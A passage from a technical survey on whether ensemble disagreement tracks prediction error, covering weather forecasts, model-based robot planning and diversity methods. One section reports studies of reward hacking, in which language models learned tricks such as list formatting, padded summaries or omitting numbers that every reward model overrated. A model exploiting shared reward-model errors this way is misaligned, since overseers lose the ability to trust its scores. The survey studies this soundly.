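Weather forecasters have long compared an ensemble's spread with its error. Suppose the true weather behaves like one more random draw from the distribution that produced the $M$ ensemble members, and that this distribution has variance $s^2$. The truth then differs from the distribution's mean with variance $s^2$, and the average of the members differs from it with variance $s^2/M$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

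$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Forecasters calculate the spread–skill ratio by dividing the spread by the root mean square error, with a small correction for $M$. The ratio should be 1, and a lower value means the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors in the earlier calculation. Errors are correlated even in a perfect ensemble, because every member's error includes the same unpredictable part of the true weather.

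Because the ratio is only an average, forecasters also use rank histograms, which count how many members fall below the true value. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, and each should occur equally often. Too many cases at both ends usually mean the ensemble has too little spread, although biases that vary by location can produce the same pattern.

These tests are misleading when applied only to extreme events chosen after the outcome is known. Suppose the weather and a perfect ensemble's 50 members all come from one distribution, which is the same every day. On the 0.1% of days with the highest values, the observed value will exceed every member about 98% of the time. A miss on a record-breaking day therefore does not by itself show that an ensemble was overconfident.

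Much of the spread in a weather ensemble comes from small changes to the starting conditions or from random noise inside one network, rather than from disagreement between models. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that the method of changing the starting conditions mainly affected the early spread, while the choice of model largely determined accuracy. One model started from many different conditions can therefore produce a realistic spread in ordinary weather and still repeat its own errors in every run.

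### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the weather model FourCastNet on records from 1979 to 2015, deliberately leaving out every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained five networks from different starting weights and ran each from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm.

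The test used 20 storms with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast showed the storm weakening at first, and its predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Across all 20 storms, no forecast reached the lowest observed pressure. A few got down to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

Networks trained on all the data did much better, and almost all their forecasts of Lee had pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained with the same number of samples removed at random also did much better, which rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. All three versions had similar accuracy on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

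When the forecasts started from a storm stronger than any in training, the networks weakened it towards strengths within the training range. This resembles the attractor effect that Berger and colleagues proposed for Dreamer, although these networks predict physical quantities.

Sun and colleagues write that the model gives "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate", but they did not compare the spread with the error. They plotted the middle half of the forecasts, and in the combined plots this band also includes differences between storms, so it is unknown whether the five networks disagreed more than usual about these storms. Even if they did, an evacuation planner who prepared for the strongest of the 255 forecasts of Lee would have prepared for too weak a storm.

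### Record heat and recent cyclones

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, report much better results for temperature. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value for the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017.

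To avoid the problem of choosing events after they happened, they compared the number of records that occurred with the number the forecast probabilities implied. Three days ahead, the ratio of observed to forecast records was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and about 0.95 for WeatherGen, so both slightly overestimated how often records would occur. The ratio was 1.48 for the leading physics-based ensemble, which underestimated how often records would occur and was also overconfident in general, with a spread–skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short range. Between 9% and 21% of records exceeded every member of an AI ensemble, compared with 39% to 45% for the physics-based one.

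The size of the advantage depends on which data the forecasts are compared with. When they were compared with weather station data, about half of the records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses may occur because a station's reading can differ from the average over the surrounding grid cell.

This is good evidence that AI ensembles can have the right spread for rare events, but not that they can extrapolate. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the models were trained on data from both. Sun and colleagues found that data from other regions helps. Networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin predicted strong storms there much better than networks trained without any strong tropical storms. Wessel and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out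 problems beyond the training data.

Cyclone winds are harder to predict than temperature. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two AI systems, which it calls GenCast and FGN, on 53 cyclones from 2025. FGN combines four independently trained networks, so part of its spread is disagreement in this report's sense. It predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. But the rank histograms for wind speed showed too little spread in both AI ensembles. The true wind fell outside the range of their members too often, especially above it. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread. The researchers did not select storms stronger than those in training, so an AI ensemble can have too little spread even for fairly familiar kinds of storm.

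### Known distances from the training data

Several of these tests use one physical quantity to measure how far an input lies from the training data: the spacing between atoms, the angle of a wing or the pressure at the centre of a storm. Researchers can increase that distance gradually and see where the spread stops growing with the error. A test at only one distance can be misleading. If Kurniawan and colleagues had stopped at a 10% change in spacing, they would have missed where the spread for graphene and graphite levelled off or fell.

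Roboticists could run the same kind of test in a simulator by training an ensemble on speeds up to 1 metre per second, then measuring its error and spread from 1.1 to 2 metres per second in steps of 0.1. The results would apply only to changes in speed, and planning may expose errors that the test does not cover.

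## Whether planning selects the errors that members share

Most tests of disagreement use inputs that researchers picked or that a trained policy happened to reach. A planner picks its inputs by how good they look. If it also penalises disagreement, it favours plans on which the ensemble members agree, including plans they all overrate. Disagreement could therefore track error well on average and still be low on the plan the robot carries out.

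Suppose five ensemble members value a dry route at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 points, and a shortcut over an oily floor at 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. The true values are 60 for the dry route and 10 for the shortcut. The planner takes the shortcut whether it ranks the routes by the average prediction, the lowest prediction, or the average minus any multiple of the spread.

### A thousand equally good plans

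A simple model shows how strongly a search favours shared errors. A planner compares 1,000 plans that all have the same true value. Member $i$ overrates plan $k$ by

$$e_{ik} = \sqrt{\rho}\,c_k + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_{ik}$$

As in the earlier calculation, $\rho$ is the correlation between two members' errors. The shared part $c_k$ and the member's own part $u_{ik}$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The planner picks the plan whose lowest prediction is highest. The table shows how far, on average, that lowest prediction exceeds the plan's true value.

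| Correlation | One model | Worst of 5 | Worst of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | 3.24 | 2.52 | 2.15 |

If the errors are independent, adding members solves the problem. The members of a five-member ensemble all overrate about 31 of the 1,000 plans, so the planner almost always finds one, but with 20 members that falls to about one plan in a million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, however, going from 5 members to 20 lowers the overestimate by less than 0.4 points.

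Nearly all of the selection acts on the shared part of the error. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared error is zero on average for a random plan and about 2.8 for the chosen plan. The most pessimistic of the five members also has an error of its own, which changes much less, from about −0.5 on a random plan to about −0.3 on the chosen one. The members also agree more closely on the chosen plan, where the variance of their predictions is about a third lower than on a random plan.

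### Plans that differ in value

Overrating does no harm in this model, because every plan is equally good. It can do harm when the plans' true values also vary. If those values have a standard deviation of 1, the best of the 1,000 plans is worth about 3.2 points more than the average plan. The next table shows the planner's results in this case.

| Planner goes by | True value ($\rho=0$) | Overestimate ($\rho=0$) | True value ($\rho=0.8$) | Overestimate ($\rho=0.8$) |
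|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average of five | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Worst of five | 2.8 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

When errors are highly correlated, planning with five models produces hardly better plans than planning with one. The worst-case rule gives a lower estimate of a plan's value than the average does, which matters if the robot has to meet a fixed limit. But it can't find a better plan in this setup, because the average already contains all the information that the members' predictions provide about a plan's value.

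The model simplifies real planning in several ways. Similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 real plans give the planner fewer than 1,000 independent chances to find an overrated one. But PETS samples new plans close to those that scored well, and some planners follow the gradient of the predicted score, so a search can move towards an error that random sampling would rarely find. Very large errors may also be more common in practice than under a normal distribution.

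*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves a bound with weaker assumptions, for panels of AI judges that pick the best of $K$ answers. Apart from any constant bias, the judges' average overrates the selected answer by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

in expectation, where $v$ limits the variance of the average's error, which correlation between the judges keeps large. The bound grows slowly with the search: going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises it by 41%. For a search that adapts to earlier scores, the proof also requires that the errors on new candidates stay centred on zero and equally well behaved, given everything the search has already seen. A planner that homes in on overrated plans may well break that condition.

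The most important simplification is that errors have the same typical size on every plan, so disagreement contains no information about the shared error. Suppose instead that half the plans are unfamiliar, with errors three times as large, and that the correlation is 0.8 on both kinds. The members' spread is then also three times as large on unfamiliar plans, which makes it a useful warning, but the worst-of-five rule gives it too little weight. The best-looking familiar plan seems about 2.3 points better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 7.0, so the planner chooses the unfamiliar plan. Subtracting a large multiple of the spread would usually lead it to choose a familiar plan instead.

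A penalty on disagreement can protect against shared errors if, among the plans the search finds, disagreement is at least higher where the error is larger, and if the penalty's weight is high enough.

### Ranking errors for policies that exploit the model

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of ranking on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper. They trained ensembles on recordings and compared several uncertainty estimates with the squared error of the predicted next state.

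The first test used recordings of the same robot under other policies. For the second, they trained policies inside the world model with no penalty for uncertainty. They kept the five policies whose predicted total reward most exceeded their real total reward and generated rollouts with them. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to see what would happen next. The table gives the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error.

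| Uncertainty estimate | Half-cheetah, other policies | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance output | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The ensemble standard deviation in the first row combines the members' disagreement with the noise they predict. The second row, MOReL's measure, contains only disagreement, and the third is MOPO's penalty. On the half-cheetah, all three ranked errors clearly less well for the exploiting policies, but on the hopper there was hardly any difference. Lu and colleagues conclude from the half-cheetah result that researchers need penalties that better detect errors arising in this kind of training.

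A correlation of 0.6 is still useful, and the hopper result is evidence that exploitation doesn't always spoil the ranking. But the test is easier than it looks, because the policies had trained without a penalty and so exploited the world model, not the uncertainty estimate. Training with a penalty pushes a policy towards states where the predicted reward is too high and the disagreement is low, and the ranking could be worse there. The test also measures errors in single predicted states, not in the values of plans.

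Lu and colleagues found that adding members to the ensemble raised the correlation in some settings and lowered it in others, depending on the robot, the recordings and the uncertainty estimate.

### Prediction error and distance from the data

In the same experiment, Lu and colleagues separately measured two things that disagreement might track, the error of each prediction and the distance from each imagined state and action to the nearest recorded pair. They then used the uncertainty estimates as warning signals.

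The ensemble standard deviation identified the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.90, and the 10% of steps farthest from the data with an AUROC of 0.79. Individual rollouts show why a step can be in one group but not the other. Errors came in short spikes, after which predictions often became accurate again. In a hopper rollout, the model made a large error at one point close to its training data and predicted accurately at another point far from it.

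This is mostly good for a planner, because a penalty based on distance alone would rule out accurate predictions about unfamiliar states, and those predictions are the main reason to have a world model. However, the alarms are less precise for rarer, larger errors. Average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, was 0.55 for the worst 10% of errors but only 0.25 for the worst 1%. Both scores are well above the 0.10 and 0.01 expected from random alarms, but most alarms for the worst 1% are still false.

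### Worst-case planning on unfamiliar roads

A few experiments have tested a worst-case rule. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) did so in simulated driving in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. Each member of their ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path in the current scene, rather than predicting what happens after an action. The planner searches for a path that has a high likelihood and leads to the goal.

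They trained the members on recordings from one simulated town, then tested the car on kinds of road that the recordings didn't contain. A trial counted as a success if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or crashing. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Planner goes by | Unusual turns | Hills | Busy town | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74 | 70 | 47 | 20 |
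| Most favourable member | 69 | 75 | 51 | 6 |
| Average of the members | 84 | 98 | 65 | 38 |
| Least favourable member | 87 | 88 | 63 | 42 |

Planning with the most favourable member worked badly, particularly on roundabouts, as one would expect if the search exploits individual members' errors. The worst-case rule and the plain average did about equally well, so the experiment is good evidence for using several models but weak evidence that pessimism helps. In the simple model with varying plan values, the worst-case rule also finds no better plans than the average.

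Even with the worst-case rule, the car failed on 58% of its roundabout trials. Another result suggests that shared errors don't explain all of these failures. Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and found that the members' disagreement four seconds earlier was a useful predictor of it. So in at least some of these cases the members did disagree, but a worst-case rule always returns some plan, and the least bad path the planner had found was still bad. Filos and colleagues raised the success rate by handing control to a human driver when disagreement crossed a threshold and retraining on what the driver did.

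Replacing the gradient search with a fixed library of 64 typical paths made the car noticeably worse on unfamiliar roads. A narrower search gives the planner fewer overrated plans to choose from, but it may include no good plan for a roundabout.

### An opponent that picks the model

*REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, turns worst-case planning into a game between two players. The policy tries to collect reward in simulated rollouts, while an opponent tries to keep the reward low by choosing which of three ensemble members predicts the next state at every step. This is more pessimistic than choosing the worst member for a whole plan, because the opponent can combine the worst predictions of different members in one rollout.

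Foffano compared this with a policy trained on the average of the three models, over ten runs per task. On cartpole, the policy trained against the opponent did much better. On a pendulum, it learned slightly faster at first but reached the same level. On a small grid of ice with holes, most versions learned faster early on.

The grid is small enough to inspect each ensemble member's predictions. In one square next to a hole, the action "down" has a true probability of 60% of moving the agent down and 20% of dropping it into the hole. After 900 recorded steps, the three members estimated the probability of falling into the hole at 98%, 97% and 91%. All three estimates were far too high, and they were so similar that it hardly mattered which one the opponent chose.

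This error was pessimistic. The premise that at least one member doesn't overrate the chosen plan would still hold, but the error would discourage the agent from making a useful move. If all three members had estimated the risk at 2%, the opponent could not have corrected them either. Foffano suggests looking for ways to make the members learn meaningfully different things.

As with the Mini Wheelbot, the agent kept collecting data and retraining its models, so the results don't show how well worst-case planning would work if the models couldn't be corrected with new data. The tasks are also very small.

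### Failure with a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can fail in the real environment even when the uncertainty estimate behind it has not missed the model's errors. A policy's real performance can therefore be a badly misleading test of that estimate.

They took the standard method for learning from recordings, which MOPO also follows, and replaced the learned world model with the real simulator. The model then has no errors and the uncertainty penalty is zero. The table gives scores on three mixed-quality datasets, with 100 being about the level of an expert policy. The first two columns use MOBILE, one of the strongest penalty methods at the time. The last uses a fix that Sims and colleagues propose.

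| Robot | Penalty, learned model | Penalty, perfect model | Proposed fix, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 108 | 85 | 109 |
| Hopper | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker | 115 | 8 | 104 |

The cause lies in how these methods estimate the long-term value of an action. They train a network $Q$ on single steps from the rollouts, using the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. To limit the build-up of model errors, the rollouts start from recorded states and last only a few steps. Some states can only be reached on the last step. Such a state appears on the right of the update as $s'$ but never on the left as $s$, so training uses its value without ever correcting it.

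If the network assigns an unfounded value of 1,000 to one of these states, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ this adds 951 to the value of a state five steps earlier. The policy learns to move toward the edge, and the estimates raise one another without limit.

Two observations support this account. In a simple two-dimensional task with the same problem, correcting the values of the unreachable states was enough to fix it, although these made up only 0.4% of the states seen in training. On one of the standard robots, the imagined rewards stayed below 10 but would have had to reach about 100 million to explain the estimated values, so model exploitation in the usual sense can't account for them.

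Sims and colleagues propose a fix that also takes the worst case, but over value networks instead of world models. They train an ensemble of $Q$ networks and use the lowest estimate for $s'$. The networks' estimates differ at states whose values they were never trained on, so the lowest estimate is usually modest there.

A policy can fail even when the uncertainty estimate is good, and a penalty can help for reasons other than model error. Sims and colleagues found that the usual penalties for model uncertainty correlate with disagreement among their value networks, probably because both are higher far from the recorded states. They argue that the penalties helped on the standard benchmark mainly by keeping policies away from the edge of what the model's rollouts reach. If so, MOPO's good scores are even weaker evidence that its penalty is large where the model is wrong.

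The edge problem is the main one on the standard benchmark because world models there are very accurate. Sims and colleagues expect a mixture of both problems elsewhere. A planner such as PETS, which adds up predicted rewards and has no value network, doesn't have the edge problem.

### Reward models as an earlier parallel

Researchers found the same selection problem in language models, where the searches are larger. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the best-scoring one. Either way, the search finds answers that the reward model overrates. Two studies from 2023 tested whether ensembles prevent this, using models that are tiny by current standards.

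In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. A much larger reward model stood in for the true quality of an answer. They point out that using the lowest of the five scores relies on the same assumption as worst-case planning.

True quality did not decline when answers were selected from up to 12,500 candidates by the ensemble members' lowest score or by their average score minus a multiple of the variance. It did decline with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the language model was trained on the scores instead, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it until a small penalty was added for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced quality.

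Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the search picked the best of many summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Choosing summaries by the ensemble's lowest score generally worked less well than choosing by its average or median.

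Separate pretraining did not stop the search from finding shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several that all members rewarded:

- A model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data.
- A model trained on summary quality doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source.
- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which leaves less to get wrong.

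Average disagreement between the reward models rose during this training, as it should when answers become unfamiliar. Someone monitoring only that average would have missed that the language model was also learning tricks that every reward model scored highly.

The two studies used different methods, which may explain their conclusions. Coste and colleagues measured quality with another reward model, which had also provided the training labels, so they would have missed any error it shared with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human judgements and looked for specific recurring faults by hand. Their evidence bears more directly on shared errors, but it consists of selected examples and doesn't show how often such errors occur.

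*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) compares the rules on 120 school maths problems, where answers can be checked. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem, all written by a very small language model. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, the judges' average for 10.0%, and both the lowest score and a penalty for disagreement for 10.8%. These differences are well within chance, though the best single judge overrated its choices more than the average did. The test is weak because the language model rarely answered correctly, but like the driving results, it gives no sign that pessimism beats averaging.

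### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on latent world models confirms that planning can lead a model into states where its predictions are wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planners that follow the gradient of the predicted outcome produce action sequences unlike an expert's. These sequences drive the model into latent states that were rare or absent in training, where its errors are large.

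*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often planning on publicly released latent models ends in what it calls an adversarial plan, by analogy with images altered to fool a classifier. It covers two common search methods, including the kind PETS uses. The models could not detect these plans, and clipping the planned actions removed only some of them. This is good evidence that ordinary searches exploit errors in latent models, but it doesn't settle whether several independently trained models would all mispredict the outcome of the same plan.

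Some current planners still use disagreement. In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot planner ends each imagined rollout with an estimate of the remaining reward and subtracts a penalty when several value networks disagree about it. The penalty's weight rises when disagreement is high compared with its recent average, so the absolute size of the disagreement matters less than its ranking. The paper describes disagreement as a proxy for the error, not a calibrated estimate of it.

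None of these studies runs a worst-case planner on an ensemble of world models and counts how often the chosen plan turns out worse than every member predicted. The closest check, the earlier one for MOReL, found no substantial overestimates. This is evidence against the most alarming version of the selection argument, at least for policies trained on one kind of recorded data.

The missing count, of plans that every member overrates, would be easy to make in a simulator for both chosen and random plans. In the model with 1,000 equally good plans, five members and a correlation of 0.8, 29% of random plans and practically every chosen plan are overrated by all five members. A similar gap in a real ensemble would mean that the search was selecting shared errors. If the two shares were close, how well uncertainty tracks error on average would be a fair guide to how well the planner will do.

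## Methods that try to make disagreement follow error

When ensemble members' errors are highly correlated, going from 5 members to 20 hardly reduces the overestimate of the chosen plan's value. Researchers have therefore tried to make the members learn different things, and to base uncertainty estimates on real outcomes as well as on disagreement.

### Random functions that training cannot remove

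In the earlier example of the robot with an oil sensor, weight decay pulled the unused weight to zero in every member, so all of them ignored oil. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by giving each member $k$ a second network $p_k$, called a prior function, with random weights that training never changes. The trainable network $f_\theta$ learns what has to be added to $p_k$ to fit the data:

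$$\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(y_i^{(k)} - f_\theta(x_i) - p_k(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $y_i^{(k)}$ is the recorded outcome plus fresh random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $\lambda$ is the prior variance of the weights. Member $k$ predicts $f_{\theta_k}+p_k$, where only $f_{\theta_k}$ is trained. Training makes the members agree near the data by cancelling the differences between their prior functions, but it doesn't enforce this cancellation elsewhere, so the members can disagree there.

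For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that each member is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior. In the oil example, the trainable weight still decays to zero, but the fixed weight keeps its random value. With a prior variance of 1, the spread is therefore 2 cm, which matches the exact posterior but is only a third of the 6 cm error. A prior variance of 9 would give a spread of 6 cm, but engineers would have no basis in the data for choosing 9.

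There is no such proof for other networks, so the evidence for them comes from experiments on exploration. The ensembles predicted long-term reward, and the agent followed one randomly chosen member at a time. In one family of tasks, the only reward lies at the far corner of an $N\times N$ grid and every step towards it carries a small penalty, so random exploration takes about $2^N$ attempts to find it. Only the ensemble with prior functions still worked on large grids. An alternative that pulls each member's weights towards their random starting values did not, although the two methods are equivalent in linear models. On a version of cartpole where the pole starts out hanging down, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

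These are strong results for exploration, where too much disagreement only wastes some attempts, but they don't compare the disagreement with a world model's error.

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for a related scheme. The scheme draws a random function from the prior, trains a network to imitate it at the training inputs, and uses the network's squared error at a new input, averaged over several draws, as the uncertainty there. Like the variance of a Gaussian process, this uncertainty does not depend on the recorded outcomes.

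The guarantee is that this estimate doesn't fall below the variance of the exact posterior. If $f$ is the random function, the best possible guess of $f(x)$ from its values at the training inputs is the posterior mean, and the average squared error of that guess is the posterior variance. The trained network $h$ is another way of guessing, so on average it can't do better:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-h(x))^2\big] \ge \mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid \text{data}]$$

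The estimate is therefore conservative compared with the posterior, but not necessarily compared with the real error. In the oil example, it is guaranteed only to be at least 2 cm.

### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together and add a force that pushes them apart. The update for member $i$ is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i\mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right)$$

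The first term moves the weights towards settings with high posterior probability. The kernel $k$ is large when two members have similar weights, so the second term moves $w_i$ away from its neighbours. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the members converge to the exact posterior as their number goes to infinity. With few members, the spread can be much too small. For the oil weight, whose posterior has a standard deviation of 1, two members with the kernel $e^{-(w-w')^2}$ settle at about −0.52 and 0.52.

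Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so pushing their weights apart doesn't necessarily make them disagree. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried pushing the members' predictions apart. On a one-dimensional regression task, this came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than ordinary ensembles or pushing weights apart did, especially in the gap between clusters of data.

However, this version compares predictions on batches of training inputs. The oil sensor reads 0 on all of them, so the oil weight doesn't affect those predictions and the repulsion doesn't change it. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists later variants that apply repulsion to internal features or to the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input. In the linear robot model, the gradient with respect to the oil reading is the oil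 weight itself, so the gradient version would push the members' oil weights apart even though the reading never varied in training.

### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Repulsion at the training inputs doesn't specify where else the members should differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, specify this with unlabelled data from the new conditions, such as photographs of oily floors without a record of how far the robot slid. They attach several heads to one network and minimise

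$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i, f_j)$$

plus an optional term that stops a head from giving every input the same label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a head fits the labelled data. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's predictions on the unlabelled data reveal about another's.

This addresses the preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues found. In the earlier example, every slippery floor in the recordings had both a warning sign and a faint sheen, and all members learned to rely on the sign. If the unlabelled photographs include shiny floors without signs, the second loss term rewards one head for using the sheen.

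Lee and colleagues use mutual information because two heads that always give opposite answers may rely on the same feature. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method but rewards opposite answers. It trains the models one after another, and each new model must fit the labelled data while contradicting the earlier ones on unlabelled inputs.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. The method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by more than 15%. When a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, the method needed only 4 labels from the new conditions to choose the right head, and it beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

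A worst-case planner wouldn't need those labels, because it could keep every head and plan against the most pessimistic one. But the heads share most of their network, so they can't disagree about anything that the shared part discards. Training also doesn't push them to differ on conditions missing from the unlabelled data. It rewards disagreement wherever the labelled data permit it, so the amount of disagreement reflects how much those data leave undetermined, not how wrong the average prediction is.

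### Searching for a more pessimistic model

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes running a separate search for each input. The search starts from a trained network and changes its weights to make the prediction for that input as different as possible, while limiting how far the weights' probability given the training data can fall. If the search finds a very different prediction, the data don't determine the answer for that input.

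A planner could run the same search on the value of a plan $\pi$:

$$V_{\text{low}}(\pi) = \min_\theta V_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(\hat\theta\mid D) - \log p(\theta\mid D) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Of all these methods, this one comes closest to meeting the requirements of worst-case planning. Premise 2 of the earlier argument requires one model that doesn't overrate the chosen plan. This method searches for such a model directly, while an ensemble contains one only by chance. The search approximates the minimum over all plausible models, which Uehara and Sun use in their proof.

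The table shows the difference for the oil example, where the true extra slide is 6 cm and the prior variance is 1.

| Models | Largest predicted extra slide (cm) |
|---|---|
| 5 members with weight decay | 0 |
| 5 members with prior functions | 2.3 on average |
| 20 members with prior functions | 3.7 on average |
| Search with a tolerance of 2 | 4 |
| Search with a tolerance of 4.5 | 6 |

The search finds the dangerous weight immediately, but only if the tolerance is large enough, and the data don't show how large it must be. Without a limit from the prior, the search could make the extra slide arbitrarily long, and the planner would reject every plan.

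In large networks, the search can also miss a pessimistic model even when one exists, because gradient methods don't explore all weights. It takes a lot of computation too, since each plan needs its own round of training. A planner could reduce the computation by searching only against its current best plan, adding the model it finds to the ensemble, and planning again.

The search also can't find models outside the model class. In the earlier braking example, every candidate predicts a distance proportional to speed, but the true distance grows with the square of the speed. With 100 training runs and a tolerance of 4.5, the search can raise the prediction at 5 metres per second from 115 cm to about 122 cm, but the true distance is 250 cm. The search can't recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded either.

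### Predicting the error from held-out mistakes

Comparing predictions with real outcomes can reveal errors that all ensemble members share. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict the main model's squared error, using data the main model was not trained on. It then subtracts an estimate of the environment's noise, and the remainder is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

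On the rough floor in the earlier example, every ensemble member was wrong by the same 6 cm. The average squared error on held-out runs there is 45, so subtracting the noise variance of 9 leaves 36, the square of the true error. The method can therefore detect approximation error and estimation bias. It needs a separate estimate of the noise, such as one from repeating the same action in the same state. A variance output trained on the same errors would not work, because it would also approach 45 and the subtraction would leave zero.

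The error predictor can learn only from recorded mistakes. If no held-out run crosses an oily floor, the predictor has to extrapolate there, and because it is also a neural network, it may extrapolate as badly as the world model. The confidence network that Mei and colleagues added to a video model has the same limit.

### Inconsistency between a model and a value function

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtain several estimates from one world model. Many agents also learn a value function $\hat v(s)$, which predicts the total future reward from state $s$. An agent can use it directly, or it can let the model predict $k$ steps and apply the value function to the last predicted state:

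$$\hat v^{k}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r_i + \gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k)$$

With a perfect model and value function, the expected result would be the same for every $k$, so the standard deviation of the results across $k$ is the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the value function rates a state at 50 points, but the model predicts 1 point at the next step, followed by a state rated at 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the two estimates are 50 and about 21, so the model or the value function must be wrong. As with ensembles, agreement between the estimates doesn't prove that the model or the value function is right.

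In one test, agents trained on different numbers of levels of five video games. Inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones. As the number of training levels grew, inconsistency on the unseen levels fell and the agents' scores there improved. In another test, a simulated walker learned from images and received reward only for good steps. At one difficulty setting, Dreamer alone scored 570 out of 1,000. Planning with a bonus for inconsistency raised this to 1,000, compared with 980 for a bonus based on an ensemble of value functions and 730 for one based on an ensemble of world models. Each score is an average of only three runs, and this was also a test of exploration.

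The method can detect more shared errors when the agent's value function learns from real rewards, because the value function then provides partly independent evidence about the model. Dreamer's value function learns only from the model's rollouts, and its training makes it consistent with the model. If those rollouts overestimate reward, as Berger and colleagues found, the value function learns the same overestimate, and the inconsistency between the two can stay low.

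### Trust that accumulates over a rollout

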